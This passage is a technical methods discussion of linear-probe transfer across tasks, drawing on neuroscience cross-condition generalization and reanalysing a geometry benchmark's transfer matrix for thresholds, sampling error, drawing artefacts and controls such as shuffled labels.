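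A threshold can fail on a new task even when the probe's direction transfers well. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) trains a linear readout to detect compliance in a language model on one subject area and tests it on another, for all 380 ordered pairs of 20 areas. The average AUROC was 0.952 within an area and 0.943 across areas, and no pair fell below 0.79. With a threshold carried over from the source area, average accuracy fell only from 90% to 88%, but accuracy in the worst cases was 56%.

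*Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) reports a more extreme case in models that take in both images and text. Some detectors with thresholds set to flag 5% of harmless cases in the source data flagged around 60% of harmless cases in the target data. They also caught many of the harmful cases, so the detection rate alone could make the transfer look successful. The paper calls confusing a bad threshold with a bad ranking "the most common error in this literature".

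The error can also go in the opposite direction. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of unsafe requests in one dataset, but it caught only 19% to 34% of toxic requests in another. The threshold was only part of the problem, because the AUROC was also lower, falling from 0.88–0.93 on the first dataset to 0.67–0.84 on the second.

### Cross-condition generalization in the brain

Neuroscientists call this kind of transfer accuracy cross-condition generalization performance. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) introduced the name in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*. They recorded neurons in monkeys during a task with two sets of rules. Each set determined whether the monkey should release or hold a button for each of four images, and which images led to a reward. The rules switched without warning. After experiencing the change with one image, the monkeys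 did better than chance on images they had not yet seen under the new rules, so they seemed to have inferred that the whole set had changed.

Bernardi and colleagues wanted to know whether neurons represented the current rule set the same way across different trials. One can check this by training a classifier to identify the rule set on rewarded trials only, then testing it on unrewarded trials.

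Testing on new trials of the same types would not have been enough. If the average activity of three neurons in four types of trial is represented as four points placed at random in space, a flat boundary can separate any two points from the other two. A classifier trained on all four types can therefore identify the rule set, including on new trials, even though the points have no meaningful arrangement. If the classifier is trained on only two types, its boundary has no systematic relation to the other two points, so its accuracy on them is at chance on average.

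They counted a representation as abstract if its cross-condition score differed significantly from what randomly placed points would give. This requirement is much weaker than perfect alignment, so they also computed a parallelism score, which Yang and colleagues identify with α. Under the cross-condition criterion, the hippocampus and both prefrontal areas they studied represented several variables abstractly at once.

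Imperfect alignment may even be useful. Johnston, Fine and colleagues (2023), in *Semi-orthogonal subspaces for value mediate a tradeoff between binding and generalization*, studied monkeys choosing between two gambles, one on the left of a screen and one on the right. If value had the same direction for both sides and the activity for the two offers simply added up, a good offer on the left with a bad one on the right would produce the same activity as the reverse. If the directions were at right angles, the two cases could be told apart, but nothing learned about value on one side would transfer to the other. In all five brain areas they examined, the two directions were less correlated than noise alone could explain, but in four they were still clearly positively correlated.

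#### An inverted axis in the human hippocampus

Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, found transfer well below chance. They recorded 726 neurons in 21 epilepsy patients, who used a joystick to chase moving squares, called prey, around a screen. Many trials had two prey. The researchers trained a classifier to tell from the neural activity whether one item was on the left or the right, then tested it on activity sorted by the position of another:

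| Trained on the position of | Tested on the position of | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's own marker | The prey the patient later caught | 73% |
| The patient's own marker | The other prey | 32% |
| The prey the patient later caught | The other prey | 26% |
| The patient's gaze | The patient's own marker | 79% |
| The patient's gaze | The other prey | 44% (not significant) |

The classifier in the third row would be right 74% of the time if its answers were reversed. Chericoni and colleagues compare the maps for the patient's marker and the uncaught prey to photographic negatives. They normalised the test activity with the mean and spread of the training activity instead of re-centring it on its own mean, which could misplace the threshold. But the test sets contained equal numbers of left and right positions, so a misplaced threshold is unlikely to explain such low scores.

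The layout of the game is a more plausible explanation. The prey fled from the patient's marker, so the one the patient was not chasing may often have been on the opposite side of the screen. Because the classifier analysis sorted raw firing rates by the position of each item in turn, neurons that tracked only the patient's marker could have appeared to represent that prey in reverse.

### How training brings directions into line

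Yang and colleagues also worked out how alignment develops during training. They started with a network without nonlinear steps, whose final layer is always the best one for the current features. Let ν be the ratio ‖q‖²/‖p‖², which compares the context-dependent part of a concept direction with the shared part, so that α = (1 − ν)/(1 + ν). The raw images have one such ratio, νₓ, and the outputs that the network learns to produce have another, ν_y. In a network with L hidden layers, after long training, the ratio in the last hidden layer is

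ν = νₓ^(1/(L+1)) × ν_y^(L/(L+1))

If the network learns to output shape and colour as two separate numbers, ν_y is zero and the alignment becomes perfect, no matter how tangled they are in the images. With νₓ = 0.7 and ν_y = 0.1, the alignment is 0.18 in the images and 0.82 in the outputs. It would be 0.58 with one hidden layer and 0.79 with ten. Depth increases the alignment here because the outputs are better aligned than the images. If the outputs were worse aligned, depth would reduce it.

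Alignment may also be lower at the end of training than it was earlier. When the initial weights are very small, it rises almost to 1, stays there for a long time and then falls to its final value. In small image-recognition networks trained on pictures of coloured cubes and spheres, alignment increased with depth and reached a higher peak when the initial weights were smaller, consistent with the theory.

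In networks that use ReLU, a common nonlinear operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, alignment depends more on the images and less on the outputs than it does in linear networks, and clean outputs no longer guarantee perfect alignment.

The theory suggests that alignment should also be higher in later stages of the visual system. Yang and colleagues tested this with published recordings from macaques viewing boats, tables, fruits and animals. For instance, a probe for limbs could be trained to separate tables from boats and then tested on separating animals from fruits. Transfer accuracy was 37% for limbs and 39% for naturalness in V4, an intermediate visual area, and rose to 60% and 66% in the inferior temporal cortex, a later area.

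An inverted axis can reflect a property that the experimenter did not consider, so the results from V4 need not mean that it has a reversed code for limbs. With only four categories, any visual property that boats share with animals, and that tables and fruits lack, would push both scores below one half.

Yang and colleagues examined a 24-layer version of DINOv3, a large vision transformer from Meta. Using 4,000 images of red and blue cubes and spheres, they measured how closely the shape direction for red objects aligned with the one for blue objects at each layer. The alignment increased with depth, as the theory predicts. This is a fairly mild test, because changing the colour alters an image much less than changing segments to triangles.

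They also tested a more specific prediction, that nonlinear steps weaken alignment. They went through DINOv3 one layer at a time, replacing one nonlinear operation in that layer with a step that passes its input through unchanged. Alignment at that layer rose or stayed the same every time. In Gemma 4, the same kind of change to the last layer raised the average alignment of translation directions from 0.21 to 0.24, and probe accuracy on new words from 94.4% to 95.3%.

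## A transfer matrix for eight geometry tasks

Premise 1 of the argument from transfer requires a probe to do better on the target task than a probe with no relevant information would. Abdullaeva and colleagues published enough scores to check this for every pair of eight geometry tasks. The tasks come from their Non-Reasoning Geometry Benchmark (NoReGeo), which tests whether AI models can recognise simple geometric facts without working them out step by step.

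### Vision-language models on the benchmark

The benchmark has 2,500 problems, 100 for each of 25 tasks. Some tasks ask for a number or a point, such as the area of a triangle or the midpoint of a segment, and others are multiple choice. Each problem exists as text with coordinates, as a dot image and as a full image. Models had to answer immediately in a fixed format, and any other output counted as wrong, even if it contained the right answer.

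Abdullaeva and colleagues tested more than 45 models. The best open vision-language model, Phi-3.5-Vision, reached about 55%, and the best proprietary model, from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, reached about 65%. People recruited online saw the dot images and reached about 74.5% on the multiple-choice tasks.

These averages combine very different scores on individual tasks. With full images, the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 99% or 100% on collinearity, diameters, triangles in semicircles and symmetric shapes. It averaged 63% on the three tasks about parallel lines, perpendicular lines and right angles, and scored 62% on pairs of mirrored points. With dot images, it was near chance on all eight tasks.

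The models in that study are now old, but newer ones still make mistakes when they read geometry from pictures. In *Geometric Parrots*, Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues (2026) tested ten commercially hosted models on computer-drawn puzzles in September 2026. On questions about plane figures, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 65.0% and Claude Opus 5 scored 63.3%. These scores are not comparable with NoReGeo's 65%, because most of the questions have more than two possible answers. In *CueClash*, Dan (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash true-or-false statements about rendered 3-D scenes. At low reasoning effort, the three models judged 76% to 86% of the statements correctly from the picture, but 99% to 100% when they received the objects' coordinates and a definition of each relation.

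### The probes and their own tasks

Abdullaeva and colleagues probed the CLIP encoder ViT-B/32 on eight yes/no tasks. Their probe takes in all 50 tokens, or 38,400 numbers. For each task they trained four versions, with the encoder either frozen or fine-tuned and on either full images or dot images. Each training run went through 10,000 images twice, in batches of 32, with a learning rate of 0.000002.

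Own-task accuracy, in per cent, was as follows:

| Task | Question | Frozen, full | Fine-tuned, full | Frozen, dots | Fine-tuned, dots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collinearity | Are A, B and C on one line? | 99 | 100 | 82 | 95 |
| Diameter | Is AB a diameter of the circle? | 100 | 100 | 67 | 97 |
| Semicircle | Does triangle ABC fit in a semicircle? | 100 | 100 | 61 | 70 |
| Parallel | Are AB and CD parallel? | 88 | 93 | 87 | 93 |
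| Perpendicular | Are AB and CD perpendicular? | 70 | 95 | 68 | 75 |
| Right angle | Is angle ABC a right angle? | 100 | 100 | 90 | 93 |
| Shape symmetry | Is the polygon symmetric about the vertical axis? | 100 | 100 | 89 | 99 |
| Point symmetry | Are P and Q mirror images in the line y = x? | 91 | 94 | 65 | 67 |
| Average | | 94 | 98 | 76 | 86 |

The averages in the last row are new calculations from the published scores, as are all unattributed averages, counts and margins of error below.

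Abdullaeva and colleagues write that a frozen encoder with a simple linear probe "performs almost perfectly". This is true of most tasks on full images, but not of perpendicular lines. On dot images, four of the eight frozen probes scored below 70%. People scored much higher than the frozen probes on dot images for point symmetry (94%) and diameters (88%), but lower for collinearity (70%) and shape symmetry (72%).

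Most probes also failed when the question stayed the same and only the drawing changed. The frozen parallel probe, trained on full images, scored 83% on dot images, but the other seven scored between 48% and 58% on the dot versions of their own tasks. Abdullaeva and colleagues saw a similar drop, from 97% to 58%, in an encoder fine-tuned on all eight tasks. They attributed this drop to CLIP's reliance on global shape cues.

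They also trained a single frozen probe on all eight tasks at once, using 80,000 full images, and it averaged 92.6%. This is not strong evidence of a shared direction, because a single probe could do this even if the eight concept directions were all at right angles to each other. If the eight directions are equally long, their average has a cosine of 1/√8, or about 0.35, with each of them. When the "yes" and "no" images are ten standard deviations apart, that is enough for 96% accuracy, provided the threshold suits every task. A probe trained on several tasks can therefore combine unrelated directions, which a probe trained on one task cannot do.

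### The case for family-level transfer

Abdullaeva and colleagues support their conclusion of "family-level transfer" with 25 transfer accuracies, ranging from 71% to 100%. With fine-tuned encoders, a perpendicularity probe scored 90% on parallel lines, and a collinearity probe scored 100% on diameters. With a frozen encoder, a semicircle probe scored 90% on symmetric shapes.

The complete matrix gives their conclusion some support. It contains 448 transfer accuracies, covering 56 ordered pairs of tasks with four versions of each probe and two kinds of test image. Two of the benchmark's categories contain more than one of the eight tasks. One contains parallel, perpendicular and right angle, and the other contains the two symmetry tasks. Accuracies above 70% are more than three times as common among pairs from the same category (12 of 64) as among all other pairs (21 of 384).

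But 10 of those 12 come from fine-tuned encoders, whose features had already changed to suit the source task. Only 11 of the 25 accuracies in the published list come from frozen encoders. Six of the 25, including one from a frozen encoder, come from probes trained on one kind of image and tested on the other, and the list does not mark which six.

The list also contains only high scores, so it cannot show how often transfer failed. It omits eight other scores above 70% that appear in the matrix. Two of these, 79% and 81%, are for transfer from parallel to right angle and would have supported the case for families.

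Two figures in the text do not match the matrix. Abdullaeva and colleagues write that parallel-line probes raised right-angle accuracy to 86% and that symmetry probes raised "circle-symmetry" to 81%. The highest score for parallel to right angle is 81%. The 86% belongs to two other pairs, perpendicular to parallel and shape symmetry to collinearity. No task is called circle symmetry, and the 81% in their list is for point symmetry to shape symmetry. These look like labelling mistakes, and they do little damage to the argument, because perpendicular and parallel are in the same category, as are the two symmetry tasks. (The benchmark results contain a similar slip. All thirteen scores for LLaVA-Mini with full images are identical to those of the text-only model Qwen2.5-7B.)

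### The matrix for frozen encoders

The part of the matrix most relevant to the argument from transfer uses frozen encoders and full images for both training and testing. Each row is a probe, each column is a test set, and each probe's accuracy on its own task is in bold. The last row, which is not in the original, gives the accuracy from always choosing the more common answer.

| Source ↓ / Target → | Collin. | Diam. | Semi. | Paral. | Perp. | Right | Shape | Point |
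|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collinearity | **99** | 73 | 69 | 54 | 47 | 46 | 49 | 55 |
| Diameter | 53 | **100** | 77 | 45 | 54 | 55 | 52 | 46 |
| Semicircle | 69 | 75 | **100** | 52 | 47 | 69 | 90 | 56 |
| Parallel | 59 | 51 | 50 | **88** | 61 | 53 | 55 | 58 |
| Perpendicular | 61 | 76 | 53 | 49 | **70** | 59 | 72 | 54 |
| Right angle | 53 | 52 | 49 | 45 | 54 | **100** | 53 | 46 |
| Shape symmetry | 53 | 79 | 62 | 50 | 54 | 54 | **100** | 62 |
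| Point symmetry | 53 | 63 | 48 | 51 | 53 | 51 | 62 | **91** |
| Constant answer | 53 | 52 | 51 | 55 | 54 | 55 | 52 | 54 |

On full images, the diagonal averages 94% and the other 56 cells average 57%. Of those 56 transfer accuracies, 32 are no higher than the constant-answer rate. On dot images, the diagonal averages 76% and the other cells average 56%.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) summarizes such matrices by subtracting the constant-answer rate from every score and calculating how much of the own-task margin remains after transfer. For a probe that detects whether a language model's answer is correct, tested across three sets of questions, Llama's margin fell from 18.9 percentage points to 15.2, so the probe retained about 80% of it. By the same measure, the frozen geometry probes retain 9% of their margin on full images and 12% on dot images.

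#### Rows with a constant answer

Abdullaeva and colleagues do not report constant-answer rates, but the matrix makes it possible to work them out. Two of its rows, both for full test images, are almost certainly from probes that gave the same answer to every image outside their own training:

| Probe | Collin. | Diam. | Semi. | Paral. | Perp. | Right | Shape | Point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
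| Right angle, fine-tuned on full images | 53 | 52 | 49 | 45 | 54 | own task | 52 | 46 |
| Collinearity, frozen, trained on dots | 47 | 48 | 51 | 55 | 46 | 45 | 48 | 54 |

In every column with two numbers, the numbers add up to exactly 100, as they would if one probe always answered "yes" and the other always answered "no". The matrix does not show which probe would be giving which answer. The same numbers also appear in several other rows.

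One of those rows belongs to the frozen right-angle probe, which scored 100% on its own task. On six of the seven other tasks, its accuracy equals one of the two constant-answer rates, and on the seventh it differs by one point. The frozen diameter probe matches the same rates on every transfer task except semicircles. The frozen collinearity probe is within a point of the opposite rates on five tasks. In total, 18 of the 21 transfer accuracies in these three rows are within a point of a constant-answer rate.

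Either a misplaced threshold or the lack of a shared direction can produce this pattern, as encoders C and B showed in the invented example, so these 18 cells are not evidence for or against shared directions. An AUROC for each cell would distinguish the two causes, but the matrix contains only accuracies.

### Sampling error

The text mentions 10,000 test images per task, but the scores in the matrix seem to come from 100. Every score for a single task is a whole percentage, even in a table that gives averages to one decimal place. The constant-answer rates range from 45% to 55%, which is normal variation for 100 images with random answers but far too much for 10,000.

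The 100 images may well be the benchmark's own problems. If so, a vision-language model that always gives the same answer should score the same as a probe that does. In the published results for dot images, five of the seven models scored exactly 52% on the diameter task, and four scored exactly 52% on shape symmetry. The constant-answer rate in the matrix is also 52% for both tasks.

The number of test images matters because it determines the margin of error. For an accuracy p measured on N images, the standard error is

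√(p(1 − p)/N)

When accuracy is near 50%, its standard error is 5 percentage points with 100 images and 0.5 with 10,000. The usual 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so with 100 images a probe performing at chance could easily reach a transfer accuracy of 57%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that this usual interval is too narrow for small test sets. In their simulations with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. For a perfect score the interval even shrinks to nothing. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which behaves better near 0% and 100%:

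| Score on 100 images | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|
| 57% | 47% to 66% |
| 61% | 51% to 70% |
| 90% | 83% to 94% |
| 100% | 96% to 100% |

A matrix also gives chance many opportunities. If all 56 transferred probes were guessing, about one would be expected to score 61% or more. In the matrix for frozen encoders and full images, 16 do. A stricter test sets the threshold so high that the probability of even one false alarm among the 56 cells is at most 5%. (This is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests.) For 100 images, a score must then be at least 67%, or at most 33%. Ten cells pass, all of them on the high side:

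| Source | Targets with at least 67% |
|---|---|
| Semicircle | Shape symmetry (90), diameter (75), collinearity (69), right angle (69) |
| Shape symmetry | Diameter (79) |
| Diameter | Semicircle (77) |
| Perpendicular | Diameter (76), shape symmetry (72) |
| Collinearity | Diameter (73), semicircle (69) |

By contrast, *Cross-subject decoding of imagined speech from scalp EEG* (2026) found no transfer between people. It trained classifiers on one person's brain signals during imagined speech and tested them on another's, for 482 ordered pairs of people. Average transfer accuracy was within 0.6 percentage points of chance in all three datasets, and no pair's result was significant after correction for multiple tests, although the classifiers did better than chance on the people they were trained on.

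The ten geometry results are not fully independent, because all probes tested on the same task are tested on the same 100 images. Four of the ten results come from probes tested on diameter, so if the "no" images in that test set were unusually easy to identify, all four scores would be higher.

### Families on full images and on dots

None of the ten pairs comes from a single curriculum category. If the two circle tasks, diameter and semicircle, count as a family too, two of the ten do. The parallel, perpendicular and right-angle tasks are the main test of the family idea, and with frozen encoders the result depends on the kind of image:

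| Source → target | Full images | Dot images |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel → perpendicular | 61 | 66 |
| Parallel → right angle | 53 | 67 |
| Perpendicular → parallel | 49 | 85 |
| Perpendicular → right angle | 59 | 78 |
| Right angle → parallel | 45 | 63 |
| Right angle → perpendicular | 54 | 62 |
| Average | 54 | 70 |

On full images, average transfer within this family is slightly below the constant-answer rate. Fine-tuned encoders show the same contrast, averaging 57% on full images and 75% on dots.

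The six cells come from only three probes and three test sets, so they are not six independent results, and testing whether 70% is unusually high as if they were could be misleading. In *The Score Is Not the Structure*, Rahbar (2026) tested for an effect of distance between languages in a study of 17 languages. The p-value was 0.0006 when Rahbar counted all 272 ordered pairs as independent. It rose to 0.155 when Rahbar shuffled the languages themselves, which accounts for each language appearing in 32 pairs.

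Eight tasks form 56 groups of three, so the same kind of test is possible here. On dot images, the family of parallel, perpendicular and right angle has the highest average transfer of the 56. The chance of ranking first by luck is 1 in 56, or about 2%. On full images, the family ranks 40th, and the top group is diameter, semicircle and shape symmetry, with an average transfer of 73%.

Even on dot images, the curriculum may not be the right way to group the tasks. Replacing right angle with collinearity gives a group with an average of 69%, almost as high as the original group's. The benchmark puts collinearity in a different category, but when the images show only dots, all four tasks depend on the directions between points.

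Rahbar also warns against interpreting transfer from a probe that does not work on its own task. In four of the 17 languages, a probe for grammatical agreement was at or below chance in the language it was trained on. Without those four, the correlation between distance and transfer weakened from −0.66 to −0.47, though the exclusion also narrowed the range of distances. For the geometry probes, this problem mostly affects the dot images. The frozen diameter and semicircle probes scored only 67% and 61% on their own dot images, so it is not surprising that the strong links between these tasks on full images disappear on dots. Poor performance on a probe's own task cannot explain why the family of line tasks does worse on full images, because its three probes average slightly higher on their own tasks there than on dots.

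### Asymmetric pairs

Some tasks transfer in one direction only:

| Pair | Forward | Reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Collinearity → diameter | 73 | 53 |
| Semicircle → right angle | 69 | 49 |
| Semicircle → shape symmetry | 90 | 62 |
| Shape symmetry → diameter | 79 | 52 |
| Perpendicular → diameter | 76 | 54 |

With a fine-tuned encoder, the collinearity probe scores 100% on diameters. If that probe really detects collinearity, the two properties must be equivalent on those test images. The fact that every diameter gives three collinear points, but not the reverse, would then not explain why the diameter probe fails on collinearity. For semicircles and right angles, Thales' theorem applies almost equally well in both directions.

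Alignment does not explain the asymmetry either, because the angle between two concept directions is the same regardless of their order. The cause must be another factor in transfer. In four of the five pairs, the reverse score equals one of the target's constant-answer rates, which suggests that the threshold is the cause. For instance, the diameter probe was trained only on pictures with a circle, and the absence of a circle in the collinearity task may change the features so much that every picture falls on the same side of the threshold.

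A source task with little variety may make this more likely. *How Much is Left?* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry in probes that estimate how many more tokens (words or word fragments) a language model will write. Across three models, probes trained on ordinary text beat a simple baseline for the target dataset in 29 of 44 transfers, while probes trained on artificial tasks, such as counting, did so in 2 of 28.

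So when transfer between two tasks works in one direction but the probe gives a constant answer in the other, the success is more informative, because the failure may just be due to the images that probe was trained on.

### Scores far below 50%

When the test images were of the kind it was trained on, no frozen probe scored below 45% on another task, and 45% is a score a probe can get by always giving the same answer. So these probes show no sign of an inverted axis like the one in the hippocampus recordings.

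Lower scores occur elsewhere in the matrix. After fine-tuning on full images, the collinearity probe scored 35% on parallel lines and 39% on perpendicular ones, and the semicircle probe scored 35% on right angles. None of these is low enough to meet the strict threshold of 33%.

One frozen probe does pass it when the kind of image changes. The semicircle probe scored 90% on symmetric shapes in full images but 30% on the dot images. The constant-answer rates are the same for both kinds of image, so these are probably the same 100 polygons with and without their sides. The correct answers would then be the same too, because a symmetric polygon has symmetric corners. A misplaced threshold alone is unlikely to produce a score this low, so the probe seems to respond to some visual property other than symmetry, one that goes with symmetry when the sides are drawn and with asymmetry when they are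 not.

A probe can also transfer poorly when the model's representations separate the target classes well. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that probes trained to recognise true statements in one dataset had an AUROC between 0.18 and 0.47 on another, where 0.5 is chance. New probes trained on the second dataset reached 0.99. The paper interprets the low scores as evidence of a direction that is "present but pointed elsewhere", and reports that the old and new directions were nearly at right angles, with an absolute cosine of 0.08. By the error formula, a cosine of −0.08 would give an AUROC of about 0.43 for groups this well separated, so the angle alone does not explain the lowest scores. One possible explanation is that the old probes' weights cancelled noise in the first dataset but amplified it in the second.

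### Signs of undertrained probes

On dot images, the parallel probe scored 90% on collinearity and the shape-symmetry probe scored 86%, both higher than the 82% scored by the probe trained for collinearity. With 100 images, a lead of eight points could be luck. But the frozen probe trained on all eight tasks also did better, with 92%, even though its collinearity training images were all of the same kind as the specialised probe's.

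A fully trained linear probe should rarely lose to a probe for a different question. It may have happened here because the probes were undertrained. Going through 10,000 images twice in batches of 32 takes only 625 steps. The optimiser, AdamW, typically changes each weight by no more than about the learning rate per step, so in 625 steps a weight can move by roughly 0.001. If the probe started from the default random weights in PyTorch, the software used here, those weights ranged up to about 0.005 in size in the first stage and 0.036 in the second.

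Much of each trained probe would then still come from its random starting weights. Small coordinated changes to 38,400 weights per output can still produce accurate answers, as the scores on full images show. But 625 steps may not be enough when the differences between images are subtler, as they seem to be with dots. The probe trained on all eight tasks had eight times as many steps.

Abdullaeva and colleagues consider two passes sufficient for such a simple classifier. They do not report results from different random starting points, so the matrix does not show how much each score would vary between runs, and this variation adds to the sampling error from the test images. They also do not report results from longer training, so a frozen own-task accuracy of 61% or 68% is a lower estimate of what a linear probe could achieve using the encoder's features.

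### What the scores imply for premise 1

Premise 1 is true of some pairs of tasks. With frozen encoders, ten of the 56 transfer accuracies on full images are too high to be explained by chance, even after a strict correction for the number of tests. On dot images, six are: those from parallel, perpendicular and shape symmetry to collinearity, from parallel and perpendicular to right angle, and from perpendicular to parallel. No pair of tasks meets this standard on both kinds of image. The probes that transfer must therefore be using information that depends on how the figure is drawn, or information that the encoder can extract from only one kind of drawing.

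The perpendicular probe illustrates how little premise 1 establishes by itself. On dot images it scored 68% on its own task, but 74% on collinearity, 78% on right angles and 85% on parallel lines. A probe that detected only perpendicularity would score around 50% on parallel lines, so this one must usually classify parallel lines as perpendicular. It easily satisfies premise 1, but it cannot be detecting the property it was trained to detect.

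## Other explanations of transfer and the controls that test them

On dot images, the perpendicular probe classifies parallel lines well, so some property must correlate with the answer "yes" in both tasks. Premise 2 of the argument from transfer is that the features have a direction for that property, and premise 3 is that the property is geometric. A high transfer score doesn't establish either premise, because the probe may respond to a side effect of how a program drew the pictures, or to the type of problem. The training images may also constrain the probe's weights so loosely that the score is partly luck.

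### Traces of the drawing method

The geometry benchmark places every corner on a grid of 41 by 41 points, so the direction of a line can help predict the answer. Horizontal, vertical and 45-degree lines pass through more grid points than other lines. Of the 2,471,624 ways to choose three grid points on one line, 35% have a horizontal or vertical line and another 17% have a 45-degree diagonal. When three points do not lie on one line, the segment AB is horizontal or vertical about 5% of the time and diagonal about 3%.

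If the program picks its "yes" images for the collinearity task at random from these possibilities, a probe that detects only whether AB runs in one of those four directions would be right on 53% of the "yes" images and 92% of the "no" images. It would score 72% on a balanced test without any information about point C. Simple slopes are also overrepresented among parallel pairs and right angles on a grid, so the probe could transfer to those tasks too.

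To check whether a decoder relies on a suspected cue, Kriegeskorte and Douglas suggest testing it on artificial images that contain only some of the distinguishing features. A decoder that separates cats from dogs, for example, might rely on the ears or the eyes. For the collinearity probe, the images could show a single segment, horizontal in half of them and tilted in the rest. If the probe's scores separate the two groups, it responds to slope.

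Training a probe on raw pixels can reveal cues that nobody suspected. In a dot image, leaving aside the letters, a weighted sum of the pixels is the sum of a separate contribution from each dot. The pixel probe's average score can therefore differ between "yes" and "no" images only if individual dots tend to lie in different places in the two sets, regardless of how the dots are positioned relative to each other. In a full image, a pixel probe can also measure the total amount of ink. If a pixel probe transfers between two tasks about as well as the encoder's probe does, the transfer is no evidence that the encoder represents geometry.

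But a pixel probe would largely miss the preference for simple slopes, because a horizontal line can appear anywhere in the picture. To detect this preference, the experimenter can measure how much of the drawing runs in each direction and train another linear probe on those measurements. Each line again contributes separately, so this probe can detect a preference for certain slopes but is poorly suited to detecting whether two lines have the same slope.

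Matching the "yes" and "no" images on a cue removes the cue rather than measuring it. For example, rotating every finished figure by a random angle makes each slope equally common in "yes" and "no" images. The semicircle and shape symmetry pair most needs such a test, as the frozen probe scored 90% there with the sides drawn and 30% without them.

### Cues to the type of problem

A probe can also succeed by recognising which task an item belongs to. This can raise a score when an experimenter pools tasks with different proportions of "yes" items, or takes the "yes" and "no" items from different tasks. It cannot raise any score in the geometry matrix, because each test set there contains only one task.

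An example from text shows how strong such cues can be. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Chameleon-7B, a model that handles text and images, 250 written navigation problems and 250 logical expressions to evaluate. A linear probe told the two apart with 100% accuracy at all 32 layers. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to vocabulary rather than to a representation of space. Words such as "left" and "forward" mark the navigation problems, and "True" and "and" mark the logical ones.

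They also tested random directions in another model, Qwen3-VL-8B, fitting only a simple classifier to each problem's position along the direction. These directions separated the two tasks with 82.5% accuracy on average, so 50% is the wrong baseline when two groups of items differ this much in format.

To remove the cue, Zhang and colleagues trained new probes on navigation problems alone. A simulator replayed each list of steps and computed where the walker ended up, and its answers agreed with the benchmark's on all 250 problems. The probes predicted whether the endpoint was ahead of or behind the start, using the 126 problems where it was either. Across ten model configurations, their accuracy was 82.5% to 90.4%, compared with 67% for always giving the more common answer. They also predicted whether the endpoint was farther away than the median, with 66% to 83% accuracy against a baseline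 of 50%.

Differences between tasks cannot explain these results, but word cues within the navigation task may still contribute. In eight of the ten configurations, the probe for "ahead or behind" worked best at the embedding layer, before the model had done much processing. A rough count of the direction words might be enough to solve some of the problems.

### Sophon and one-way transfer

When training changes the model itself, the answer words can become a shortcut too. *Sophon* (Gazak, Swindle and Fletcher, 2026) uses generated pictures of a blue and a red set of dots with the same pattern, with one set shifted, scaled or rotated. The dots lie on a single line, on an x–y grid (Cartesian coordinates) or on a grid of circles and rays (polar coordinates). The questions ask whether the two sets are aligned, which way the red dots should move, which of two images shows better alignment, or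 how large the change is.

Gazak and colleagues trained LoRA adapters for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 1,000 examples, using either one coordinate system or all three, and repeated the single-system training with three random seeds. Accuracy, in per cent, was as follows:

| Training | Cartesian questions | Line questions | Polar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4 | 45.0 | 50.8 |
| Cartesian only | 93.0 | 66.2 | 51.7 |
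| Polar only | 77.6 | 72.8 | 67.3 |
| All three | 88.0 | 79.5 | 62.0 |

Polar training raised Cartesian accuracy by 22 points, but Cartesian training raised polar accuracy by only one point, less than the variation between seeds. Gazak and colleagues also found an asymmetry in two other models, although Cartesian training raised polar accuracy in those models by 8.5 and 13.1 points.

Several details suggest that polar training transferred better than Cartesian training because of how the model learned to answer questions, rather than because knowing polar geometry includes knowing Cartesian geometry. After Cartesian training, accuracy on polar questions about direction fell from 51% to 26%, because the model answered them with Cartesian direction words. Polar training improved accuracy on polar questions by 16.5 points, less than on either of the other two kinds, so part of what it taught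 probably applied to all three. Gazak and colleagues also probed the encoder after training on 1,000 mixed examples and found that probe accuracy had changed by less than one point, so the training had mainly changed how the language model turned existing information into answers.

They list three possible causes of the asymmetry: the answer words overlap, the polar pictures vary more visually, and polar relations may be easier to re-express in Cartesian terms than Cartesian relations are in polar terms. The experiment does not separate these causes. Reporting transfer separately for questions answered with "yes" or "no", or with "A" or "B", would help, because those answer words are the same in every coordinate system.

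*Sophon* also includes a good test for drawing artefacts. Gazak and colleagues redrew the same dots in different styles and tested four trained models without retraining them. Replacing round markers with square ones lowered scores by at most four points. Replacing red and blue dots with green and orange ones lowered scores by 14 to 30 points, although colour does not affect the geometry. Swapping the roles of red and blue lowered three models' scores by 17 to 26 points and the fourth's by only two. All these scores stayed above chance, so the models had learned something about position, but their answers also depended partly on the colours in the training pictures.

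A frozen probe does not carry answer words from one task to another, so the vocabulary shortcut cannot explain the asymmetric pairs in the geometry matrix. Still, *Sophon* gives a reason not to treat one-way transfer as evidence that one kind of geometry builds on another.

### Probes with more inputs than training images

The frozen geometry probes had 38,400 inputs and only 10,000 training images. Such a probe can fit any labels unless some images' features are weighted sums of others'. Requiring a particular score on each training image gives 10,000 equations with 38,401 unknowns, the weights and the constant. These unknowns can vary in 28,401 independent ways without changing any training score.

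Those variations can change the scores on another task, so two probes may agree on every source image and still transfer differently. This weakens premise 2, because the direction that transferred may be only one of many that fit the source task equally well. Ordinary gradient descent never moves the weights along the undetermined directions, so the weights keep their random starting values there. A penalty on large weights can shrink these values, but with the settings that Abdullaeva and colleagues used, it shrinks the weights by only about 0.001% over all of training.

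#### Shuffled labels

To find out what a probe can score by luck, an experimenter can shuffle the labels among the source images, retrain the probe and test it on the target task. Repeating this 1,000 times gives a distribution of chance scores. If the probe trained on the real labels scores higher than 95% of those trained on shuffled labels, its score is unlikely to be luck.

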